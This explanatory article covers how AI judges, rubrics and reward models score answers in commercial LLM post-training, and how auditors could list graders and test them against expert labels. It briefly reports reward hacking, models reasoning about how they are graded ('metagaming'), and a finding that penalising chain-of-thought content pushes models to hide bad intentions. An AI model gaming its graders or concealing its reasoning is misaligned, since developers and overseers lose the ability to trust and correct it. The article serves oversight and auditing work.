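# Who audits the AI judges that train commercial models

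## How AI judges train commercial models

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, is trained in two stages. During pre-training, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. During post-training, the developer, the company that trains the model and chooses how to score it, turns this text predictor into a product that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain tone. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

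Software nearly always scores a model's answers during training, because people could not keep up. When the Chinese developer StepFun trains a model on tasks that depend on human preference, each round uses 512 prompts and eight answers to each, according to its technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). That makes 4,096 answers to score per round. Any automated system that supplies such scores is a grader, and the number that training tries to increase is the reward. A judge is a grader that is itself a language model, working from written instructions. If a judge overrates long answers, the model it trains will increasingly give customers long answers.

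### One training step

In an invented example, someone taking the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The developer has a rubric for this prompt, which is a written list of weighted criteria. The model writes four answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The judge receives the prompt, one answer and the rubric, and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The software then adds up the weights of the met criteria and divides by the total weight, which is 10 here.

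| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 4 | met | met | – | – |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 3 | met | – | met | – |
| Tells the user to check with a pharmacist or doctor | 2 | met | met | met | met |
| Stays under 100 words | 1 | – | – | met | met |
| Score | | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
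| Advantage | | +1.4 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 |

The last row is what the model actually learns from. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, introduced the calculation in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) under the name group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each answer *i* in the group,

advantage*ᵢ* = (score*ᵢ* − mean of the group's scores) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

The mean here is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.21, so answer A gets 0.3 ÷ 0.21, or roughly +1.4. (That is the population formula. The sample formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.24 and advantages of ±1.2. Which convention a developer uses affects the estimate, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, points out.)

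To update the model, the software then assigns each answer's advantage to every token (a word or part of one) in that answer. It raises the probability of the tokens in answer A and lowers the probability of those in answer D, while B and C contribute nothing. Standard GRPO limits how far a single update can move the model. A run repeats this process with new prompts for hundreds of steps or more.

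Only the differences between scores within a group affect the advantages, so a judge that marks every answer down by the same amount does no harm. The size of the gaps can matter very little. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 would produce exactly the same advantages as the scores in the table, so a slight but consistent preference can affect training as much as a strong one. When all four scores are equal, the model learns nothing from the prompt.

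Answers B and C both scored 0.6, so training treats them alike, even though B warned about bleeding and C did not. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general defect of adding up points, because different patterns of met criteria can get the same reward. The paper proposes a statistical model that estimates quality from the whole pattern.

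Finally, a single wrong verdict changes the advantage of every answer in the group. Suppose the judge mistakenly credits answer C with the bleeding warning. C's score rises to 1.0, the group mean rises to 0.7, and the advantages become about +0.7, −0.4, +1.1 and −1.5. Training now encourages C most, even though it left out the warning, and discourages B, which included it.

Some developers vary this formula. StepFun, for instance, trains a second network to estimate how well an answer will do. But these variants depend on the grader in the same way.

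### Checkers, reward models and judges

The cheapest of the three main kinds of grader is a rule-based checker, which is ordinary code that runs a program's tests or compares a final number with the known solution. It returns the same verdict every time and, as a practitioner's guide called *Judges* puts it, "can't be talked out of it". (The guide uses "judge" for both code and language models, and engineers also say "verifier", so an auditor should ask what a developer means by these words.) *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) describes two limits of these checkers: they work only where someone can specify a verifiable answer, and they may reject good answers. The second limit is relevant to StepFun's work on science and mathematics questions, where model-based verifiers beat a standard rule-based mathematics checker by an average of 2.0%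 in a trial of 450 training steps.

A reward model is a network trained on comparisons. People, or sometimes other models, pick the better of two answers, and after many thousands of these choices the network can give a new answer a single number as a score, with no reasons attached. It can also learn to favor features that were merely correlated with the preferred answers, such as length or formatting.

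A language model can serve as a judge without extra training, although developers often train it for the job. An engineer can change what the judge rewards by editing a text file, and a rubric-based judge can record a verdict on each criterion, which an outsider could later read. However, *Judges* lists some well-known faults: language models tend to favour the answer they read first, the longer answer, and text that resembles their own.

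Developers accept those faults because for many tasks they cannot write a rule to score the output. Code cannot establish, for example, whether the reply about warfarin explained the danger in terms a worried patient would follow. Where nobody can check an output directly, feedback from people or AI remains the main way to train models, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale. The resources that judges need vary widely. Liu and colleagues used four machines to train a small model and another four to run the judges, which wrote out their reasoning before scoring. The judge in a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), by contrast, cost about $12 for 50 training steps.

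Commercial developers typically use several graders side by side. StepFun uses rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science. It grades open-ended chat with a model that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, and research reports with a judge that uses a rubric. DeepSeek's report on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a simpler division, in which checkers and test cases grade whatever is easy to verify and a rubric-guided judge grades the rest. DeepSeek has dropped the traditional reward model.

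### From human ratings to rubrics

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces how this kind of training developed. In 2022 reinforcement learning from human feedback became the standard method. People compared answers, and a reward model learned their preferences and did the scoring. The same year, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced some of those people with a language model given a short list of written principles. In 2024 a method called Rule Based Rewards broke safety behaviour into small written rules and fed the verdict on each rule directly into the reward. Rubrics specific to each prompt came next.

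Shan and Shao draw a useful distinction between a constitution, which is a set of criteria fixed before anyone has seen the prompt, and a rubric, which is what those criteria become once the prompt is known. For an auditor, the practical difference is volume. One person can read a constitution in an afternoon, but a single medical training set of the newer, rubric-based kind contains about 155,000 separate criteria.

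The change also had a commercial reason, which The Verge and New York Magazine described in *You Could Be Next*, published in Chinese translation as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Chatbots trained on human ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable, and the industry feared a plateau. Software was the exception because a computer can test whether code runs. Developers set out to create similar tests for other kinds of work, and have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what makes work good.

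### The "Rubrics as Rewards" experiment

The 155,000 criteria come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested the idea. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells training data, so they have a commercial interest in the result. But they published their rubrics and instructions, so theirs is one of the few such systems that outsiders can examine in detail.

The training data consisted of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, each with a reference answer. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, turned each reference answer into a rubric, averaging 7.5 criteria, and labelled every criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, was the model being trained. It wrote 16 answers per prompt, and a third OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored them. Training used those scores to update Qwen2.5-7B over 300 steps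 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge checked each criterion separately and software computed the weighted sum, as in the warfarin example. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10. They mainly compared these with a judge that gave a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

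The implicit version did best overall. It beat the judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria ("the response is concise" and so on) did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. In a second experiment the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

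| How the model was trained | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no grader | 20.4% |
| Judge, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge with model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped, and a model could write them about as well as physicians if it had a good answer to work from. They helped more when the judge was weaker. Rubrics raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a seven-billion-parameter judge, and from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini.

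The HealthBench figures may overstate the improvement, though, because GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both during training and in the main evaluation. Part of the gain may come from the model learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. This is much less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed right answers, and the gain there was much smaller.

The weights mattered surprisingly little. When the researchers removed the importance labels, the score went from 37.2% to 38.8%, a difference they treat as minimal. Removing the Pitfall criteria changed nothing, which they attribute to models having trouble anticipating the mistakes that matter. The wording of the criteria may be a simpler explanation. A footnote describes Pitfalls as phrased positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so that meeting one earns credit. But the printed instructions told the rubric-writing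 model to begin each Pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the sample medical rubric includes a Pitfall of this kind, about failing to mention the risks of overcorrecting a patient's blood acidity. Unless someone reworded such items before training, a judge that took them literally under the explicit formula would have rewarded the model for the omission. Finding this kind of fault requires reading the rubric alongside the formula, because a benchmark score does not reveal it.

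In the same sample, the reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over four hours, and the rubric makes that figure an Essential criterion. If the figure had been wrong, the judge would still have graded responses against it.

### Grading in training and grading in benchmarks

GPT-4o-mini graded both a benchmark and training answers in that study, but the concern here is grading in training. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. If a judge makes an error in grading one, the published score is wrong but the model is unaffected, whereas an error in training changes the model. The model also gets thousands of attempts against the same judge, so its answers will tend to exploit any flaw that raises its score, a process engineers call reward hacking.

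Evaluating a model and training it are easy to confuse because the same materials can serve for both. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) presents a set of expert-written rubrics as a benchmark, on which the strongest model met every criterion in only 40.4% of tasks, and also argues for using expert rubrics as training rewards. Careful researchers separate the two roles. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained against one judge and measured the result with a panel of three others from different model families. When a developer reports that its judge agrees well with experts on a test set, that is information about the judge, but it doesn't show how training with the judge affected the product.

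### The people and firms behind a grader

Behind every score in the warfarin table stands a series of decisions, often by people who never meet.

The developer's staff first decide how the model should behave, and some companies publish the result as a model specification. Contractors then do much of the work of turning these general aims into criteria for particular prompts. *You Could Be Next* follows one contractor, a former journalist and content marketer given the pseudonym Katya, who took a job with Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. She joined several hundred people who were inventing questions a user might ask, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours, and reviewers then checked the results. No one told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for; managers spoke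 only of "the client". After two days the project stopped without warning, and it was later cancelled. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody, Mercor's chief executive, compares the work to an English professor writing a rubric for an essay.

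A model can also write the scoring criteria, as GPT-4o did for Scale AI. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes the rubric and another acts as the judge, with both trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In this system, no person has to write the criteria that decide a score.

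The judge may come from a rival or supplier, as in the Scale AI study. StepFun builds its judge from an earlier version of the model it is training. While the judge is being trained, a second model cuts its reward if it reaches the right verdict through bad reasoning. DeepSeek goes furthest in *DeepSeek-V4*, where the model being trained also acts as the judge and learns both jobs together. DeepSeek argues that this makes the scoring more robust, because the judge can draw on the model's full reasoning ability, and that it needs very little human annotation. That may well be right about ability, but it is less reassuring about blind spots, because a model that does not know about a drug interaction is unlikely to notice when an answer leaves out the warning.

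Setting the weights is the choice that looks most like a policy decision, and the engineers running the training often make it. The Scale AI researchers picked theirs by hand. Their implicit method leaves the weighting to the judge, so there is no explicit formula to inspect. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the human weights for evaluation but uses an algorithm in training to shift weight towards whichever criteria the model can currently learn from. Under such a scheme, the weights the experts wrote would not show an auditor how the criteria were weighted in training.

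Engineers also decide how to turn the judge's verdicts into rewards. StepFun's judge for research reports can mark a criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied, but its engineers found that the middle category often disagreed with experts' preferences, so they converted the three verdicts into two. For open-ended chat, they subtract a penalty for length and give no reward to an answer with invented citations or overconfident claims. Each of these rules is a sensible judgement about what users should get, implemented in a few lines of a training program.

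Graders can influence a commercial model indirectly. DeepSeek uses its graders to train more than ten specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trains the final model to imitate them. The model customers use therefore inherits the graders' preferences through the specialists, and an auditor who looked only at the last stage of training would find no grader there.

A patient who asks a model about warfarin sees only the answer. The contractor who wrote the grading criterion may not know which company's model it was used to train, and the judge's supplier may not know what the scores were used for. Only the developer can see the whole process, and it has commercial reasons to keep most of it private. This raises the questions of who outside the company should be able to check these choices and what they would need to see to do it properly.

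## Listing the graders and what developers disclose about them

An audit starts with a list of the graders. StepFun alone uses four kinds, and a developer that edits a rubric halfway through a training run has in effect introduced another. Without a complete list, an auditor could test one judge thoroughly and never learn that a second was rewarding the opposite behavior.

### What a grader record should contain

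The table gives the minimum for one grader, with invented entries for the judge that scored the warfarin answers.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | A supplier's model, identified by dated snapshot, with its settings |
| Prompt | Full text of the judge's instructions, version 14 |
| Rubric and formula | Four criteria weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1; weights of met criteria divided by 10 |
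| Weight in the total reward | 0.8, alongside 0.2 for a reward model that scores style |
| Share of training | 6% of prompts in the last stage, none earlier |
| What the judge receives | The user's question, one answer and the rubric; no reference answer or chain of thought |
| Who wrote it | A contracted pharmacist wrote the criteria; the developer's engineers set the weights |
| Test results | Agreement with pharmacists on 500 answers, and the share of bad answers accepted |
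| Change history | Every edit, with its date, its reason and the training steps affected |

The record has to give the judge's exact version. Anthropic's documentation, quoted in the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, says that model names with a snapshot date always refer to the same model, while aliases move to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. A developer that called its judge by an alias could therefore finish a training run with a different judge from the one it started with. Anthropic also retires old models, with at least six months' notice, so an auditor may be unable to run the judge again two years later. For that reason, the developer should keep the judge's verdicts as well as its name. Where the judge is the model being trained, as in *DeepSeek-V4*, it changes throughout the run, so the record needs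 saved copies from several points.

A reward model has no prompt or rubric to list, so the record should instead include the comparisons it learned from and the instructions given to the people who made them. A judge can write out its reasons, but these are weaker evidence than they appear. *RubricBench* (2026), a paper on rubrics written by models, warns that judges without explicit constraints often make up critiques to justify a biased verdict.

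A grader's weight in the total reward can be a poor guide to its influence on training. Suppose the judge has a weight of 0.8 and the style grader 0.2. On one prompt, the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, because all the answers cover the medical points, while the style scores have a standard deviation of 0.30. Multiplying each weight by its spread gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the judge and 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 for style. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, their variances add, and style accounts for 0.06² ÷ (0.04² + 0.06²), or about 69%, of the variation in the reward. The style grader therefore largely determines what the model learns from that prompt, despite having a fifth of the total weight. A useful record lists the typical spread of each grader's scores next to its weight.

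The share of training needs a similar correction. The record should include the number of the grader's prompts that produced any difference in total reward, since the model learns nothing from the rest. The record should also cover intermediate models, such as DeepSeek's specialists.

An auditor should also check whether the judge can read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Training that penalises particular content in this reasoning pressures a model to hide bad intentions while behaving as before, according to Davies and Bearman (2026) in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

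Auditors can check whether the list of graders is complete by comparing it with the code and logs from the training run, because the training software has to call every grader to get a score from it. Each component of each logged reward should match an entry in the list, and any component without an entry is a missing grader. Interviews can't establish that the list is complete, since the engineers who know about the medical judge may never have heard of the style model.

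Academic researchers routinely publish some of this information. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* names the dataset used to train its judge and rubric writer, the model then trained with the judge, and the tests run on the judge. It also explains that shuffling the order of the answers during the judge's training greatly reduced its bias towards a particular position. These details make up much of a grader record and take a few paragraphs to report.

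### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, one of the few measures of AI companies that researchers have kept up over several years, scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, each worth one point for adequate disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, with an average of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

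The fall in the average score since 2024 overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several stricter. They also added four companies that scored badly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. Without those four, the average would be about 49. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped publishing the computing power and energy it used for training. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, and the researchers had to gather the information on six of the 13 companies themselves.

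The bigger problem for someone auditing graders is that none of the 100 indicators covers judges or rubrics. Reward models appear only in the notes on energy, carbon and water, where developers are asked to make clear whether their totals include training these models.

A few indicators come close to covering training judges. One requires developers to list every stage of development, and the sample answer lists five, one of which is just "RLHF", or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another requires the objective of each stage, and the sample objective for RLHF is that it "aligns model outputs with human preference judgments". A third covers other models that the developer's model depends on or derives from, with fine-tuning, merging and distillation (training one model to imitate another) as examples. A developer could reasonably leave out a rival's judge. The most useful indicator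 covers the instructions that developers give to the people who produce their data. This would include the brief that a contractor such as Katya received, but not the criteria she wrote. A developer could therefore score 100 without naming any training judge or publishing any part of a rubric.

When Stanford CRFM scored Anthropic's disclosures about its Claude 4 models, Anthropic received 3 of the 34 points for how it built the models and 43 of the 66 for the models themselves and their use. It earned a point for publishing which behaviours it permits and prohibits, but none for disclosing its training stages or their objectives. Anthropic commented that each stage has "numerous objectives that we do not exhaustively list out".

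### What system cards and technical reports contain

The main document a developer publishes with a new model is its system card, which mostly reports tests of the model's abilities and risks. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training is a few short paragraphs long. OpenAI explains there that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason before it answers, but does not name what scored the answers. In the overview, OpenAI writes that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor because of improvements that extend to "our grading during reinforcement learning". So OpenAI changed its graders or how it used them, but the remark includes no details that an outsider could check.

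OpenAI keeps a dated change log for the card. Nineteen days after publication, it corrected Astra's results on HealthBench because it had misconfigured the evaluation. It also warns readers against comparing scores with those in older cards, since its policies and graders change. These notes concern tests of the finished model, but a similar log for training graders would give auditors the change history they need.

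Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has more than 240 pages but covers training data and process in less than one. Anthropic says that after pre-training, the model went through substantial post-training to align its behaviour with Claude's constitution, its statement of the values it wants the model to have. It also says that paid workers help by choosing between answers, evaluating safety and trying to provoke bad behaviour. It names no grader in this part of the card. Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 5 keeps this format, and its contents list puts training, crowd workers and usage policy on the same page.

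The Opus 4.8 card's account of training does not identify the graders, but other parts of the card discuss them. One section gives examples of the model speculating about graders in its reasoning, and another presents preliminary evidence that the model is aware of them even when it does not mention them in writing.

The technical reports from StepFun and DeepSeek are more informative. Each gives a partial list of graders, which an auditor could use to decide what to ask for next. The reports describe the methods, but an auditor would still need the rubrics and the exact versions of the judges.

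Both companies also release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can run the model, but the weights contain no readable record of what graded it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of its national model. A fuller release is therefore possible, at least for a developer without shareholders.

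### From a published specification to a rubric

Developers have been more willing to publish how they want a model to behave than how they score it. A specification leaves open how much each aim should count, and those weights can change which answers training encourages. In the warfarin rubric, the bleeding warning carried 4 points and brevity 1. Swapping those weights raises the score of answer C, which leaves out the warning, from 0.6 to 0.9, and lowers the score of answer A, which covers all the medical points, from 0.9 to 0.6. Training would then encourage C and discourage B, which did warn about bleeding. Both rubrics are consistent with a specification that asks for accurate and concise health advice.

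The Astra card shows how many steps can lie between the two documents. OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out principles for how its models should treat teenagers. OpenAI turns these into safety policies for users it believes are under 18, with stricter thresholds on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. It then included teen safety in Astra's post-training, and reports that Astra beat its predecessor in all six categories of its teen-safety tests. The card's teen-safety section doesn't give the thresholds or the criteria a grader would use to score a single answer, so a parent who had read the Model Spec still wouldn't know how much credit the model earned for declining a question about dieting compared with answering it carefully.

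Anthropic explained this link in more detail on an earlier page about the constitution, quoted by Stanford CRFM. The company wrote that the model uses one principle each time it judges which of two answers is better, and sees each principle many times during training. An auditor would want to know how often each principle was used, since a rarely used one would have had little influence, however prominent it was in the document. This description may also be out of date. The Stanford researchers gave Anthropic no credit for its past writings on training because the company had not made clear whether they applied to Claude 4.

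### Arguments for and against disclosure

The simplest reason to publish rubrics is that outsiders can then find mistakes in them, such as the possible fault in the Scale AI study's Pitfall criteria.

Davies and Bearman give two further arguments for publishing measurements of how well outsiders can monitor a model's chain of thought. Regular disclosure would reveal a gradual decline before it causes a failure. It would also ease a coordination problem, because a developer may hesitate to pay for good practice without some assurance that its competitors are doing the same. Both arguments also apply to disclosure about graders. A company that spends heavily on checking its judges currently gets little public credit for it.

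But their own example suggests that publicity has limits. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning, drew considerable criticism, and released the model anyway.

Developers' most common objection is commercial. Anthropic told the Stanford researchers more than 20 times, in nearly identical words, that information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. It gave this answer about both the sources of its synthetic data and the water it used in training, which suggests a blanket policy more than a judgement about each item. The objection is strong for rubrics, because they are expensive to write and a competitor could train on a published set the same day. It is much weaker for the number of graders, the dates of changes or the results of tests, none of which would help a rival build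 a better judge.

Some developers also fear that outsiders would exploit what they learned. This risk is smaller for a training judge than for, say, a spam filter, because the public cannot submit answers to it. But contractors can, and one who knows the judge's prompt could write work that passes without being good. An attacker could also read a safety rubric to find out what it fails to cover. Anthropic has similarly said that publishing its security incidents would show attackers its weak points, and it keeps some risk evaluations private because they contain dangerous information. These are good reasons to withhold the text of safety rubrics from the public, but not from an auditor.

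A less familiar objection to publishing rubrics is that they could end up in the training data of later models, since developers train on text from the web. A model might then learn what graders reward without learning to do the task well. Anthropic gives this as another reason for keeping evaluations private. Models already reason about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". Anthropic found a tendency of this kind in Opus 4.8, with apparently modest effects on behaviour.

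Keeping a rubric secret offers only partial protection, because a model can learn a judge's preferences by trial and error during training. Developers could also reduce the risk by publishing a rubric only after they stop using it, or by adding a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the document and remove it from training data. The string protects only models whose developers look for it.

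### Disclosure in tiers

All three objections are strongest against publishing everything to everyone, which developers don't have to do. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish a few indicators and give qualified third parties access to the raw chain of thought, which companies have legitimate reasons to keep from competitors. They also leave the choice of test open, partly to make it harder to game.

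Different readers need different information. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 28% of the users thought that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. The survey was about generative AI in general, and the researchers recruited the policymakers largely through personal contacts. It supports giving each group its own form of disclosure, but it doesn't show which information about graders each group should get. The following division is one possibility.

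| Who | What they would receive | What the developer could keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Types of grader used for each subject, who wrote the criteria, headline test results, dated summary of changes | Judge prompts and most rubrics |
| Business customers | Sample rubrics and known weaknesses for their field, and notice of changes | Full rubric sets and safety rubrics |
| Auditors | Complete records, training logs, and the ability to run the judge on new answers | Nothing relevant to the audit, subject to confidentiality |
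| Regulators | The auditor's findings, notice of serious faults, and full records on request | Only what the law allows |

Business customers may be the easiest group to satisfy. According to Stanford CRFM, the four companies in the Transparency Index that sell mainly to other businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they built their models. Corporate buyers may be asking for this information and getting it, although the sellers may also have less to lose by sharing it. A hospital buying a medical assistant could request sample rubrics in its contract.

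Under tiered disclosure, the public cannot tell whether the auditor saw the real records. A developer could partly address this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each record when it is made. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any later edit to the file would change the code. The rubric would stay secret, but an auditor or a court could later confirm that they had the version that existed during training. Hashes would not reveal a grader that the developer left off the list, so the auditor would still have to compare the list with the training logs.

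## Testing whether a judge scores correctly

Once an auditor has a full list of graders, they can treat each judge as a measuring instrument and compare it with something more trustworthy. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, distinguish two properties of such an instrument. Reliability means that repeated measurements give the same result, and validity means that the result measures what people want it to measure. An AI marker that measured only essay length would be highly reliable but have little validity.

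Christodoulou and Wheadon, who run the school assessment company No More Marking, add that marking changes what it measures. If an AI marker rewards long-windedness, teachers will eventually teach pupils to be long-winded. Reinforcement learning has the same effect on a model, which gets far more practice against a single marker than a pupil does.

Reliability is easy to test by running the judge several times on the same answers and counting how many verdicts change. Testing validity takes more work because someone has to establish which answers are good.

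### The use, the sample and the labels

The auditor first writes down the judge's purpose, including which prompts it grades, what kind of verdict it gives and which mistakes would do the most harm. Rotou and Rupp (2020), in *Evaluations of Automated Scoring Systems in Practice*, also consider a scoring system's specific purpose and the quality of the human scores when they evaluate it. The purpose matters because accuracy in one setting often doesn't carry over to another. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. Accuracy also varies by subject. On *RubricBench*, a set of 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, Gemini 3 Flash used rubrics it had written itself and picked the better answer in 58% of pairs overall, but in 74% of the instruction-following pairs and only 25% of the safety pairs.

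The sample should come from answers the trained model wrote during the run, since those are what the judge graded. A random sample gives a fair estimate of overall accuracy, but a capable model may write only 30 bad answers in 1,000, too few to show how the judge handles them. So the auditor needs extra bad answers, and can't get them by collecting the judge's rejections, because that would leave out every bad answer the judge accepted.

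Bad answers from a weaker model are easy to collect but may be too easy to spot. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by asking one strong model each question repeatedly and, where it got some answers right and others wrong, pairing a right answer with a wrong one. Both answers come from the same model, so differences in style give the judge little help. The pairs also resemble the comparisons in GRPO, which scores a model's answers to the same question against each other. This method works directly only where an answer key exists. Elsewhere, experts have to label enough answers to find the bad ones.

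Auditors should report the random and targeted samples separately. In *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, Dong and Darr (2026) examined the software that marks New Zealand's school literacy test. The 32,406 responses they studied from 2026 included many that the software had flagged as uncertain or that scored near the pass mark. They warn that their results do not estimate performance across all responses, and suggest adding a random sample.

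At least two experts should then label each answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third should adjudicate any disagreement. Less qualified people may be no more accurate than the judge, in which case their labels can't show where it is wrong. Tan and colleagues point out that people assessing hard questions may favour the answer that seems more plausible or is longer. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot by the research organisation RAND in which the best automated grader did as well as non-experts, and sometimes better.

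Experts also make mistakes. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that most of their big disagreements between people and AI came from someone pressing the wrong button or struggling with bad handwriting. Rereading the disagreements makes sense, but correcting only those labels makes the judge look more accurate than it is, because label errors that match its verdicts remain uncorrected. The auditor should also have experts reread a random share of the agreements.

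### Comparing verdicts with labels

Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 answers to health questions, 800 of them good and 200 bad. The table compares two invented judges.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted, of 800 | 760 | 780 |
| Bad answers accepted, of 200 | 20 | 40 |
| Agreement with experts | 94% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 20% |

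Agreement, or accuracy, is the share of answers on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict. It can look high for poor reasons: a judge that accepted everything would agree with these experts 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Judge A accepts 78% of answers and the experts accept 80%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.78 × 0.80 = 62.4% of answers and both would reject 0.22 × 0.20 = 4.4%, so they would agree on 66.8%. They actually agree on 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.668) ÷ (1 − 0.668), or about 0.82. A judge that accepted every answer would have a kappa of zero.

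The false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that the judge accepts, which for judge A is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200), or about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%. Only the 200 bad answers in the sample of 1,000 affect this estimate. Halving the margin would take four times as many bad answers, or 800. Even a judge that accepted none of the 200 could have a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

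Judge B makes the same number of mistakes as judge A, and its kappa is almost identical, but it accepts twice as many bad answers. Training encourages whatever the judge accepts, so for a medical product judge A is clearly the better choice. (The number of bad answers that earn a reward also depends on how many the model writes, which the next section takes up.)

The auditor should then sort the errors by type. Judge A's 20 false positives might break down like this:

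| What is wrong with the answer | Bad answers | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a safety warning | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| States a wrong fact or dose | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| Invents a source | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| Does not answer the question | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Discusses the wrong drug | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Missing warnings account for more than half of the errors. With only 40 examples, the margin of error is about 14 points, but even the low end of the range, 16%, is well above the overall rate. The developer can now rewrite the criterion on warnings, and the auditor can sample more answers that lack them next time.

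Many judges give marks on a scale, where missing by one point is less serious than missing by three. The usual statistic for these judges is quadratic weighted kappa. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) explains that it corrects for chance agreement and penalises larger gaps between scores more heavily. It squares the gap, so a three-point miss counts nine times as much as a one-point miss.

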